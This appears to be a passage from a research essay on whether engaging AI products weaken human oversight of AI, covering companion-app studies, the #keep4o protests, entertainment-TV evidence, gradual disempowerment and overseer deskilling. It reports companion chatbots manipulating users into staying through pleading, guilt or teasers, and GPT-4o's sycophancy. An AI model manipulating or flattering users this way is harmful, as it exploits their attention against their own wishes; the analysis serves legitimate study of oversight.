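Neither trial chose people who were already attached to an AI, and such people may respond differently. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app with many invented characters. Only 12 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51 percent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Of the 237 who donated their chat histories, 93 percent had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

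Users who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than the others, by 0.48 on a standardized scale. The gap was wider among those who used the app intensively or told it a lot about themselves. For users as a whole, though, more intensive use went with higher well-being. Fang and colleagues found the opposite with ChatGPT, but they measured minutes of use, while Zhang and colleagues used a questionnaire about how involved people were with their chatbots.

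Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, says in a Stanford news item (2026) that people in many cases "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Like the survey of Replika users, this one can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. People with few friends were somewhat more likely to use the app mainly for companionship. But social circle size, age, gender, relationship status and time on the app together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in who used it this way.

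*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness appeared to lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots for company appeared to make them lonelier. Because the study did not randomly assign participants, something else in their lives could explain both patterns.

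In earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite, AI companions reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation, though less so as the weeks went by. So a user who says that a companion made her feel better last night is probably right, but she may be no better off after a month of use. As with social media, averages could hide harm to a few people, and those most at risk may use these apps for hours.

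### Apps that resist goodbyes

The clearest evidence of chatbots holding people against their wishes comes from how they respond to goodbyes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, the characters responded to 37 percent of the goodbyes by trying to keep the user there. Some said it was too soon to go, some pleaded, and some described grabbing the user's arm.

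The rates varied widely:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so De Freitas and colleagues had expected it to behave differently. Chai's result is more surprising, since its developer had published a method for making conversations longer. Of the other five apps, Chai had the lowest rate of clinging goodbyes. The app may have changed since 2023, but its low rate is a reason not to assume that clinging goodbyes come from engagement training. Developers could have written them into the characters' instructions, or the models could have picked them up from romantic fiction.

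De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and send it a goodbye. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Those who got a polite farewell stayed 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those told that the chatbot wanted "to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Pleading, guilt and the grabbed arm also kept people longer than the polite farewell did, but were less effective than the "one more thing" message.

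The promise of one more thing kept people chatting by making them curious, and the cruder tactics did so partly by making them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Of the people who continued after a manipulative message, 75 percent repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. This fits premise 1's condition about considered preferences unusually well, because people had just said they wanted to leave and then kept chatting.

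But the delay was less than a minute and a half, and people also answer a friend who says "one more thing" as they are leaving. Some participants may also have thought they were being paid to reply. In a further experiment, the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers. The tactics also require the user to say goodbye, which happened in only 12 to 23 percent of the real chatbot conversations that De Freitas and colleagues checked.

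### Generated video

A feed of generated video would combine the recommender system's ranking with an unlimited supply of clips. In September 2025, Meta launched such a feed, called Vibes, and OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing generated videos. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), OpenAI wanted some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that goes to TikTok and YouTube.

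Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs as it shifts focus* (2026) cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that people downloaded the Sora app 100,000 times on its first day, although they needed an invitation. It reportedly reached a million downloads sooner than ChatGPT. But by January 2026 it had dropped out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Six Months After Its Viral Launch* (2026) puts monthly downloads at 3.3 million in November 2025 and 1.1 million in February 2026. OpenAI announced in March that it would close the app. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives April 26 as the last day for the app and website, and September 24 for the service that let other companies use the model.

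This looks like novelty wearing off, the fourth test for a supernormal stimulus. If generated clips were much more compelling than human ones, an app full of them should not have faded within months. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because downloads count new users, and an app can keep devoted regulars while attracting fewer newcomers. Sora also had to compete with apps where people's friends and favorite performers already were.

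OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes the closure as part of a shift toward business customers when computing power was scarce. EcomCrew estimates that Sora earned about $2.1 million in total from in-app purchases, far too little to pay for the hardware, however popular the app was. Meta, which has a huge advertising business, could afford to run Vibes at a loss for much longer, so Sora's closure is a poor guide to Vibes' prospects.

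The success or failure of a separate app can't show whether generated clips hold people's attention better than human-made ones. To find out, a platform would have to mix both kinds in one unlabelled feed, rank them with the same system, and compare how long people watched and what they thought of the clips the next day. It could then add labels for some users. If those users watched less of the generated video, part of the appeal of human-made video would come from knowing that a person made it, which a generator can't supply however widely it searches.

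### What companies earn from

Not every chatbot company profits from long conversations. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee brings in the same amount whether she chats for ten minutes or ten hours, but the ten hours cost the company more in computing. She is paying for an assistant that solves problems, and will cancel if it wastes her time. This is a good argument about work assistants, and it fits the low usage that Fang and colleagues found.

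The argument is less convincing for companion apps, whose product is the conversation itself. When De Freitas and colleagues tested Replika, it sold paid extras and carried no advertising, yet it responded to nearly a third of goodbyes by trying to keep the user from leaving. A subscriber who feels guilty about leaving may also feel guilty about canceling. Assistants may not always rely on subscriptions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was working on advertising for ChatGPT, although in December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to delay those plans and improve the product first.

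Developers have also made promises. OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. These commitments are specific, and the later one addresses the mistake the company had just made. Chalkidis and Søgaard found little similar concern across the industry. In the technical documents of seven American and Chinese model families from 2022 to 2025, developers rarely considered addiction or lost skills, although nearly all discussed hate speech and factual errors. This search would miss promises made elsewhere, such as in blog posts.

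Optimizing chatbots for users' long-term satisfaction is better than optimizing them for first impressions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, this would have removed most of the reward for making a chatbot warmer. But it wouldn't protect everyone, because a widower who has stopped seeing his friends could still report that he was very satisfied with his AI companion.

### How close these products come to the painted rod

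Companion chatbots are the best candidates for a supernormal stimulus among current AI products. The natural stimulus is an attentive friend, and the wish for company surely evolved. Kirk and colleagues also varied the chatbots' warmth by degrees, as Tinbergen varied single features of his models. Appeal and attachment rose with warmth up to +0.5 and then fell, much as gull chicks lost interest in rods that were too thick. The typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, so developers may already be near the most appealing level. But nobody rated a warm human being on the same scale. The peak could lie well within the range of ordinary human friendliness, in which case the most appealing level of warmth would not be supernormal.

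Other tests give mixed results. Most of the extra appeal of warmth disappeared within twenty conversations, but some remained. The lack of any lasting benefit fits the idea of a stimulus that triggers a response without providing what the response is for, but a few minutes of company a day may be too little to help anyone, even when it comes from a person. None of these experiments let people choose between a chatbot and an equally patient and available human. Without that comparison, convenience explains the appeal of companions about as well as exaggeration does.

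Flattery is a second candidate, since people want approval and a model can give far more of it than an honest friend would. Researchers could test it with the method Kirk and colleagues used for warmth. The GPT-4o episode suggests that they would again find a peak, beyond which people notice the flattery and object.

No current product has passed all five tests, and the second half of premise 2 has only partial support. Generative AI widens the search, and training on approval can steer it toward things that people later regret. So far it has mostly found flattery, neediness and suspense, which people have long used on one another. None of these studies shows a model holding someone's attention better than another person could.

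## Whether absorption in entertainment weakens the will to supervise AI

Entertainment doesn't have to be a supernormal stimulus to weaken oversight, and ordinary television may already have drawn people away from public life.

The first half of premise 4 is about the will to supervise AI, which could weaken in three ways. Entertainment may take up time people would otherwise spend on public life. It may make them too content to want to intervene. Or they may become attached to an AI system and defend it against anyone who tries to correct it. The first two would reduce political activity and the third would increase it, so a fall in political activity would not be evidence of attachment. The best evidence on time and contentment comes from television and social media, and it concerns citizens and voters, so it is weak evidence about a developer approving an agent's commands.

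### Italian towns behind the mountains

In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi built a national television network, later called Mediaset, by buying local stations. Its channels gave 63 percent of their airtime to light entertainment and 27 percent to movies, and had no newscasts until 1991. RAI, the state broadcaster, gave more than half of its airtime to news and education. In 1985 about half of Italians could get a good Mediaset signal, and by 1990 nearly everyone could.

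*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) compared towns that had a strong signal in 1985 with towns that had a weak one. Towns near a transmitter differ from remote ones in many ways, so the study compared towns within the same small area and adjusted for how strong each town's signal would have been without any mountains. The remaining differences in signal came mainly from which hills happened to be in the way, and they had no clear relation to how the towns had voted in the 1970s and 1980s.

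Berlusconi entered politics in 1994. His party, Forza Italia, won about 0.85 percentage points more of the vote where the signal had been one standard deviation stronger, and a similar gap persisted until 2008. But turnout did not fall where people had spent more years with game shows and movies. The estimated effects on turnout are slightly positive for all six elections from 1994 to 2013, though only the last is clearly different from zero.

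The evidence of withdrawal from public life comes from people who were under ten in 1985. Among them, a signal one standard deviation stronger lowered the share who were interested in politics as adults by about 15 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 24, and membership of voluntary associations by about 10 points. Those with a stronger signal also did worse on reading and arithmetic tests. Durante and colleagues found no clear effect on political interest in any older group, so the channels may have prevented children from developing an interest in politics, but don't seem to have displaced one that people already had. This is a reason to worry about children who grow up with chatbots, but it gives little reason to worry about today's adult overseers.

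The Italian case also bears more directly on oversight, because an entertainment company's audience helped defeat the party that wanted to regulate the company. Berlusconi ran for office partly because he feared a victory by the left, which had criticized Mediaset's dominance and wanted to reform the media industry. Durante and colleagues estimate that without entertainment television his coalition would have won 18 fewer seats in 1994, out of the 463 that the two main coalitions contested. Viewers who were 55 or older in 1985 had become loyal to the channels, and when Mediaset introduced newscasts that favored its owner, they were more likely to watch them. These viewers kept taking part in politics, but in support of the owner.

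### Dresden without Western television

Contentment is harder to study than turnout, because people who are content may have less to complain about. East Germany provided an unusual test. Most of the country could receive West German television, but the Dresden district mostly couldn't because of its terrain and distance from the transmitters. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used a once-secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter of 1988–89. In the Dresden district, 64 percent said they never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent elsewhere.

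Kern and Hainmueller compared the regions rather than viewers and non-viewers, since people who disliked the government may have been keener to watch. They divided the difference in attitudes between the regions by the difference in viewing. For example, if people outside Dresden score 0.14 points higher on a four-point scale of attachment to East Germany, and the share who watch is 66 percentage points higher there, the effect of watching is 0.14 / 0.66, or about 0.21 points, for people whose viewing depended on reception.

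After adjusting for age, parents' occupations and other differences, the researchers found that watching Western broadcasts raised support for the government by 11 to 15 percent on three questions, the opposite of what most scholars had assumed. The method works only if Dresden was otherwise similar to the rest of the country. Dresden did not appear unusual in its housing, consumer spending or votes in the 1946 elections, and results were similar in Greifswald, a northern town that also had poor reception.

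Entertainment seems to be the reason. Watching West German television raised people's satisfaction with their leisure options by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Their attachment to West Germany was slightly lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Emigration applications were consistent with these survey answers. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception had 6.0 applications per thousand residents, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception. Officials in the town of Weissenberg reported that every applicant there withdrew after residents put up an illegal satellite dish. The officials had a motive to exaggerate because they were pleading to keep the dish, but the county figures don't depend on their report.

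This is good evidence that entertainment can make people more tolerant of those who govern them. That tolerance did not save the East German government, which fell within a year of the survey even though 85 to 90 percent of East Germans regularly watched West German television. A later study by Kern, described in The Monkey Cage (2011), compared similar counties with and without reception and found no support for the view that the broadcasts, which included Western news, had spurred the protests.

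The comparison with AI is also limited because television relieved boredom, which was one of East Germans' complaints about their government. An entertaining chatbot does nothing to address people's worries that AI will take their jobs or escape control.

### Leaving Facebook before an election

If social media takes time from public life, people who quit should become more active in it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27 percent of each group $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the American presidential election. The others got $25 to stay off for one week, so that everyone experienced leaving.

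Leaving Facebook lowered political participation by 0.167 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.090. The researchers measured participation across six activities, including attending a rally, giving money, signing an online petition and talking about politics. Most of the fall was in posting about politics and signing petitions online. Turnout hardly changed, and the results rule out an effect larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

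People who left Facebook also knew less about recent news, by about 0.1 standard deviations. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a similar experiment during the 2022 French election, found an effect in the same direction. Those who kept Facebook spent about 43 minutes a day on its mobile app. Those who left spent roughly 10 more minutes a day on other social apps and only one more on news apps, and the researchers couldn't observe how they spent the rest of the time they saved.

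This counts against the displacement argument, but less than it seems to. People who were paid to leave Facebook lost a distraction, but they also lost a place to post about politics. A companion chatbot doesn't offer petitions or political discussion with friends, so time spent with one may displace public life without providing another way to take part in it. Five weeks is also too short to reveal anything like the effect on Italian children, and people see election news whether or not they use Facebook.

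What a platform shows its users also matters. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, found that a Facebook message encouraging people to vote raised turnout in the 2012 American election. The company that runs a feed decides whether to use it in ways that can distract people from politics or in ways that can get them to vote.

### The protests over GPT-4o

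Attachment has produced the clearest political activity of the three. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after users protested. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that ChatGPT could switch users from the model they had picked to another in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. Users protested throughout under the hashtag #keep4o.

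In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Some users had named their chatbot and believed it could not exist on another model. Others were mainly angry at having no choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52 percent also mentioned users' rights, compared with about 15 percent of the other posts.

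*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) reports that in 150 posts from the first two days, 78 percent of those in Japanese and 38 percent of those in English expressed attachment. Naito argues that once users are attached to a system, companies and regulators can no longer easily change it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) similarly reports that a researcher described the attachment itself as a safety concern. Neither the posts nor the researcher's warning can show that attachment prevents a correction. To judge that, we need to know what the protesters were objecting to.

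People who ask for a discontinued product back are making an ordinary consumer complaint, however upset they are. They would be resisting oversight if they opposed a change meant to make the system safer. The retirement of GPT-4o was partly such a change, since OpenAI said that GPT-5 did less to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, but it was also the replacement of an old product with a new one. Switching models during emotional conversations is more clearly a safeguard.

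*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) provides data that roughly separate these objections. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Of the 27,560 posts that made one or more specific demands, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, and 42 percent called for continued access to GPT-4o. About 21 percent opposed changes to how the model behaved, including safety measures and the switching of models.

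At most about a fifth of these posts opposed a safeguard, and probably fewer, because the category also includes complaints that the model had got worse. The most common demand was for more accountability from an AI company, which is a demand for oversight. Wu has not yet tested how reliable the classification of demands is, so these shares could change.

A much smaller group, 3.5 percent, wanted ways to preserve the model or run it independently, for example by having OpenAI release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Granting this would have reduced control the most, because once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies other people have made.

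The protest was also small. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, about one for every 80,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025, although many people who minded will not have posted on X. The protesters still won a reprieve of about six months, but they could not win a second, even though they posted more in February 2026 than ever before. A small group of attached users can therefore delay a company's decision, which could matter if the model were dangerous.

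East Germans had resisted losing their entertainment in much the same way, even though it had made them more tolerant of the government. When officials ordered the removal of a satellite dish that served 4,000 households in Marienberg, the residents' protests were so large that local party officials took their side.

A better test of Naito's argument would build on the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which randomly gave people warmer or colder chatbots. At the end of such a trial, researchers could tell everyone that a regulator had found a fault in their chatbot and wanted to withdraw it, then ask whether the regulator should be allowed to. If people with warmer chatbots objected more often, that would be evidence that attachment makes people resist oversight and not just feel sad.

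### Losing influence while paying attention

All of this assumes that people who want to supervise AI are able to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if they still wanted to use it. According to the paper, economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

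The argument is that institutions need people less as AI does more of the work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to pay for labor. If most of that went to the owners of machines instead, workers would have less to spend and strikes would no longer threaten anyone. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Machines would also produce more of the culture and companionship, so what spreads through a society would depend less on what people create for one another. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from AI can spend the money on influencing laws and opinion. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to those that don't. Eventually, people would be unable to change the outcome, even if no AI system had seized power.

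East Germans had no free elections, but they did have the second kind of influence. Their government allowed satellite dishes to avoid a confrontation with thousands of citizens. It would have had less reason to do so if its factories and police could have run without people.

Absorbing entertainment is secondary to this argument. It could make people slower to notice what was happening, but the argument would work just as well if everyone were alert and worried. In the scheme by Sterz and colleagues, the process the argument describes threatens an overseer's causal power, the only condition that distraction doesn't affect.

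One objection is that political power doesn't depend only on work, since politicians compete for pensioners' votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so pensioners' influence doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked. Oil-rich countries are a closer comparison, because their governments can rely on oil revenue instead of taxes on wages. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive for decades after a government comes to depend less on taxpayers.

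Another objection is that people could use AI to defend their interests. A system that reliably did what its user wanted could read every bill before a parliament and explain which ones would harm her. Kulveit and colleagues think obedient systems aren't enough, because a system that obeys a company will pursue whatever benefits the company, even when it's bad for people. That seems right, but how much it matters depends on whether citizens have systems as good as the companies'. They also assume that machines will outcompete people at nearly everything, including jobs where customers want a person. They describe a mechanism but don't measure how far it has gone.

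### A worried public

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, far more American adults were concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and the concerned share was larger than in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If entertaining AI products made people content with AI, concern should have fallen as people used them more.

This is the best evidence against the contentment argument, because it concerns AI itself and a whole country, but it isn't conclusive. National figures combine heavy users with people who avoid AI, so the heaviest users could be growing more relaxed while everyone else grows more worried. Opinion might also have been even more negative if the products had been less pleasant. To find out, pollsters would have to follow the same people over several years and record how they use AI.

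People also have to act on their worry about AI before it can contribute to oversight. Telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast takes a few seconds, but voting on it means ranking it above prices, health care and everything else at stake in an election. Suppose that out of 1,000 voters, 640 think AI is developing too fast and 80 think it is developing too slowly. If 2 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second would change their vote over AI, about 13 voters would push for slower development and 12 for faster, so the eight-to-one majority would have almost no effect on the result.

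The #keep4o protesters knew exactly what they would lose, when they would lose it, and which company to blame. Most people who fear that AI will slip out of human control in ten years know none of these things, so they lack the same motivation. This difference would exist even without absorbing products, since people have always found it hard to organize around distant, shared risks. But attachment could widen it by increasing the number of people who will fight for a particular system, while the number who will fight for a safety rule stays the same.

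### Who services the machine

Some people may willingly give up supervising AI. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He expected most of us to refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had. Critics have replied that people may refuse mainly because they prefer the life they already have.

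In a milder hypothetical case, a retired engineer spends his evenings helping his town check the AI systems it uses. After a year he tries an app that generates stories around his choices, and decides he would rather spend his evenings on that. He sleeps well, sees his family and on reflection has no regrets. The first premise is false in his case, because his response to the app agrees with his considered preference, but the town has still lost an overseer.

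Whether his will has weakened or he has made a choice depends on how he came to prefer the app. If he always found the checking dull and did it only because he had nothing better to do, the app gave him a better option. If he used to care about the checking, and the app gradually changed his tastes because that kept him playing, his present satisfaction is weaker evidence that he chose freely. One way to tell would be to ask him to take a month away from the app and then decide again. If he made the same decision, that would be good evidence that he chose freely.

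Even then, the choice affects other people. Nozick told his readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in. A discussion of oversight can't ignore it. Suppose ten volunteers check the town's systems, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of spotting a serious fault. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. When the engineer leaves, that chance rises to 13 percent. If eight more follow him, it reaches 80 percent, and if the last one leaves, nobody will find the fault.

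If the fault would cost each of 100,000 residents $10, the engineer's departure raises the town's expected loss by about $27,000, but his own share of that is 27 cents. He could know this, weigh his own interests sensibly and still choose the stories. Nobody is obliged to spend every evening checking software, and he owes the town less than a paid evaluator who watches videos during working hours owes an employer. But the residents would gain from paying him much more than 27 cents to come back.

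## Whether using AI weakens the ability to supervise it

If the town did pay the retired engineer to come back, he might be worse at the job than before. A year of engrossing stories could have made it harder for him to concentrate on a dull report, or he could be out of practice because he had let an AI system do this sort of reading for him. The superstimulus argument depends on the first kind of damage, which comes from pleasure. The second kind comes from convenience and would weaken overseers even if the software were boring.

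### Short videos and attention

Most of the evidence on pleasure concerns short videos. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who used short-video apps more tended to have poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control (−0.41), which is the ability to stop oneself from acting on impulse. If video use and attention both follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.38 means that about 62 of every 100 people with above-average use have below-average attention, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

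The results on cognition come from only 14 of the 71 studies, all of them conducted in China, as Brown (2025) points out in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*. Most of the 14 asked people to rate their own attention and self-control instead of testing them, according to Silicon Canals, an online magazine. Cognition also correlated more strongly with scores on addiction questionnaires (−0.37) than with time spent watching (−0.20). Using the weaker correlation reduces the 62 people to 56.

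Brown takes this as a sign that the videos may not be the cause. If they were, more watching should do more damage. It also seems just as likely that people with poor self-control end up scrolling compulsively. The second point is convincing. Addiction questionnaires measure whether people can stop watching, and self-control questionnaires measure much the same thing about life in general, so some of the correlation comes from the overlap between the questions. The first point is weaker, because people are bad at estimating their phone time, and such errors make any correlation look smaller than it is.

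A newer review of young people has the same problems. *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 studies of people up to the age of 25 and rated the certainty of the evidence as low in 12 and very low in the other 30. None of the studies used phone logs, and their thresholds for excessive use ranged from two to seven hours a day. One study measured brain activity in 29 Austrian students and found a weaker response to rare targets in the 14 who said they watched more than four hours a day. But this group was small, and its members may have differed from the other students before they installed TikTok.

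Lin and colleagues used both a one-time comparison and a long-term experiment in 2024 research, which Nguyen and colleagues describe in a passage that fackel reproduces in *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus*. Heavier users of short videos had poorer sustained attention in the comparison, but the experiment found no significant change in attention after people watched short videos. A single null result can't rule out harm, but the link between short videos and poor attention remains a correlation that nobody has shown to be causal.

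### Two weeks without mobile internet

The causal evidence on phones in general is better. For *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online with other devices. The researchers randomly chose 242 to start immediately. The rest used their phones as usual for two weeks and then started the block.

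To measure attention, Castelo and colleagues used a five-minute test in which people press the space bar when they see a city and do nothing when they see a mountain. Nine out of ten pictures are cities, so pressing becomes a routine that people have to interrupt for the occasional mountain, which is somewhat like approving an AI agent's requests.

The average accuracy score rose from 2.75 to 2.91 in the group that blocked the internet immediately, and went from 2.85 to 2.81 in the waiting group. When the waiting group then blocked the internet, its score rose to 3.00. Someone who correctly presses for 98 percent of the cities would also press for about 24 of every 100 mountains at a score of 2.75, and about 20 at a score of 2.91. Castelo and colleagues compare the improvement to being ten years younger. But only 58.5 percent of participants did better after the block than before it, and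 about half would do so by chance.

The trial shows that internet access on a phone can reduce sustained attention. The block also stopped email, news and all other internet use on the phone, so the trial doesn't show that feeds are responsible. The result may not apply to people who are content with their phone use, since 83 percent of the participants were fairly or very motivated to cut back. Participants also knew the purpose of the study and may have tried harder on the test after two weeks of effort.

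Only 119 people kept the block active for at least ten of the 14 days, and their attention improved barely more than the average participant's. Castelo and colleagues suggest that cutting back may be enough. Part of the improvement may also have had little to do with the internet. The changes in sleep, social contact and use of time that improved people's mood did not explain the gain in attention.

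The phone's immediate effect on someone supervising an agent may matter more than any lasting effect on their concentration. Castelo and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which the sound of notifications made people worse at demanding tasks. *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory*, a paper on remembering to do things later, describes "attention residue", the theory that part of a person's attention stays on the previous task after they switch to another. If the theory is right, a developer who returns from a video to approve a command would still be thinking partly about the video, even if her attention were normal in general.

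### The irony of automation

The worry about convenience is much older than feeds. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation* is about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate as much of a job as they know how to, partly because people make mistakes, and leave a person to watch the machine and step in when something goes wrong. But that person now gets little practice at the job, and because she no longer controls the plant, she knows less about what is happening in it at any given moment. When she does have to step in, the situation is likely to be unusual and difficult, and a more reliable machine will have left her less prepared for it.

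Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening to people who use AI agents. Suppose a developer has written a company's billing software and knows from experience that refunds cause trouble. She then lets an agent write the code for a year. At first she loses track of where the program handles refunds, though she could still find out by reading it. Later she may become slow at reading code and forget what usually goes wrong. She can relearn the program in an afternoon, but rebuilding lost skill takes longer. A newcomer who has used agents from the beginning may never acquire the skill.

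Studies of these effects therefore test the rival explanation, that convenience alone makes overseers worse.

### Colonoscopies, code and essays

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centers that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare how doctors performed without it before and after its introduction. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent (145 of 648).

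These were experienced doctors, and a fall of six percentage points means that about 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 would learn that they had an adenoma. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so the patients or the workload may have changed in the meantime. Convenience would be the cause whether the doctors lost skill or became less attentive, but three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. They may instead have grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen and looked less carefully when there was none. They might break that habit much faster than they could regain a lost skill.

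A randomized experiment measured how well people learn in the first place. In 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterward, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

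The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill an overseer of a coding agent needs most. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do well on the quiz, while those who had it do the work tended to do badly. But they chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it doesn't show how much these programmers would know after a year, but it is good evidence that people can complete a task with AI without learning enough to check the next one.

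The most widely publicized study in this area is also the weakest. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote short essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Activity in different parts of the brain was least connected in the ChatGPT group. In the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had handed in, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. When people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it in a later session, their brain activity was still less connected than that of people used to writing unaided.

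Mitchell and colleagues cite this as initial evidence of a measurable negative effect on cognition. But people who let a machine write an essay do less work, so we would expect them to show less brain activity and struggle to quote the essay. Only the later session could show whether an effect lasts after people stop using the tool, and just 18 people took part in it, nine of whom had ChatGPT taken away. Those nine were also writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, while the comparison group had already practiced. The study supports the claim that people engage less with work they delegate, but not that delegating damages the brain.

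### Thirty-six programmers and a faulty agent

Unlike these studies, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had people supervise an AI agent. Its 36 participants ranged from beginners to advanced programmers. Each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent got one task right. In another, it made an error that caused an automatic check to fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining task, it made a "silent" error, which the check did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

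Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79 percent) they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

They had not simply neglected to check. One task was to add up a customer's charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled amounts, but the agent's code ignored the refunds too. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each of the 71 silent defects:

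- In 65 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required one.
- In 40, they checked something specific to the task.
- In 35, that check produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, they understood what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they then fixed the defect. They fixed two more by other routes.

About two-thirds of the missed defects (29 of 43) got past people who had checked nothing specific to the task. Many of these people had rerun an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work, which looks like supervision and probably felt like it to them.

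More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If Bainbridge was right that automation erodes skill, these figures suggest that programmers who lose skill this way would fix fewer silent defects.

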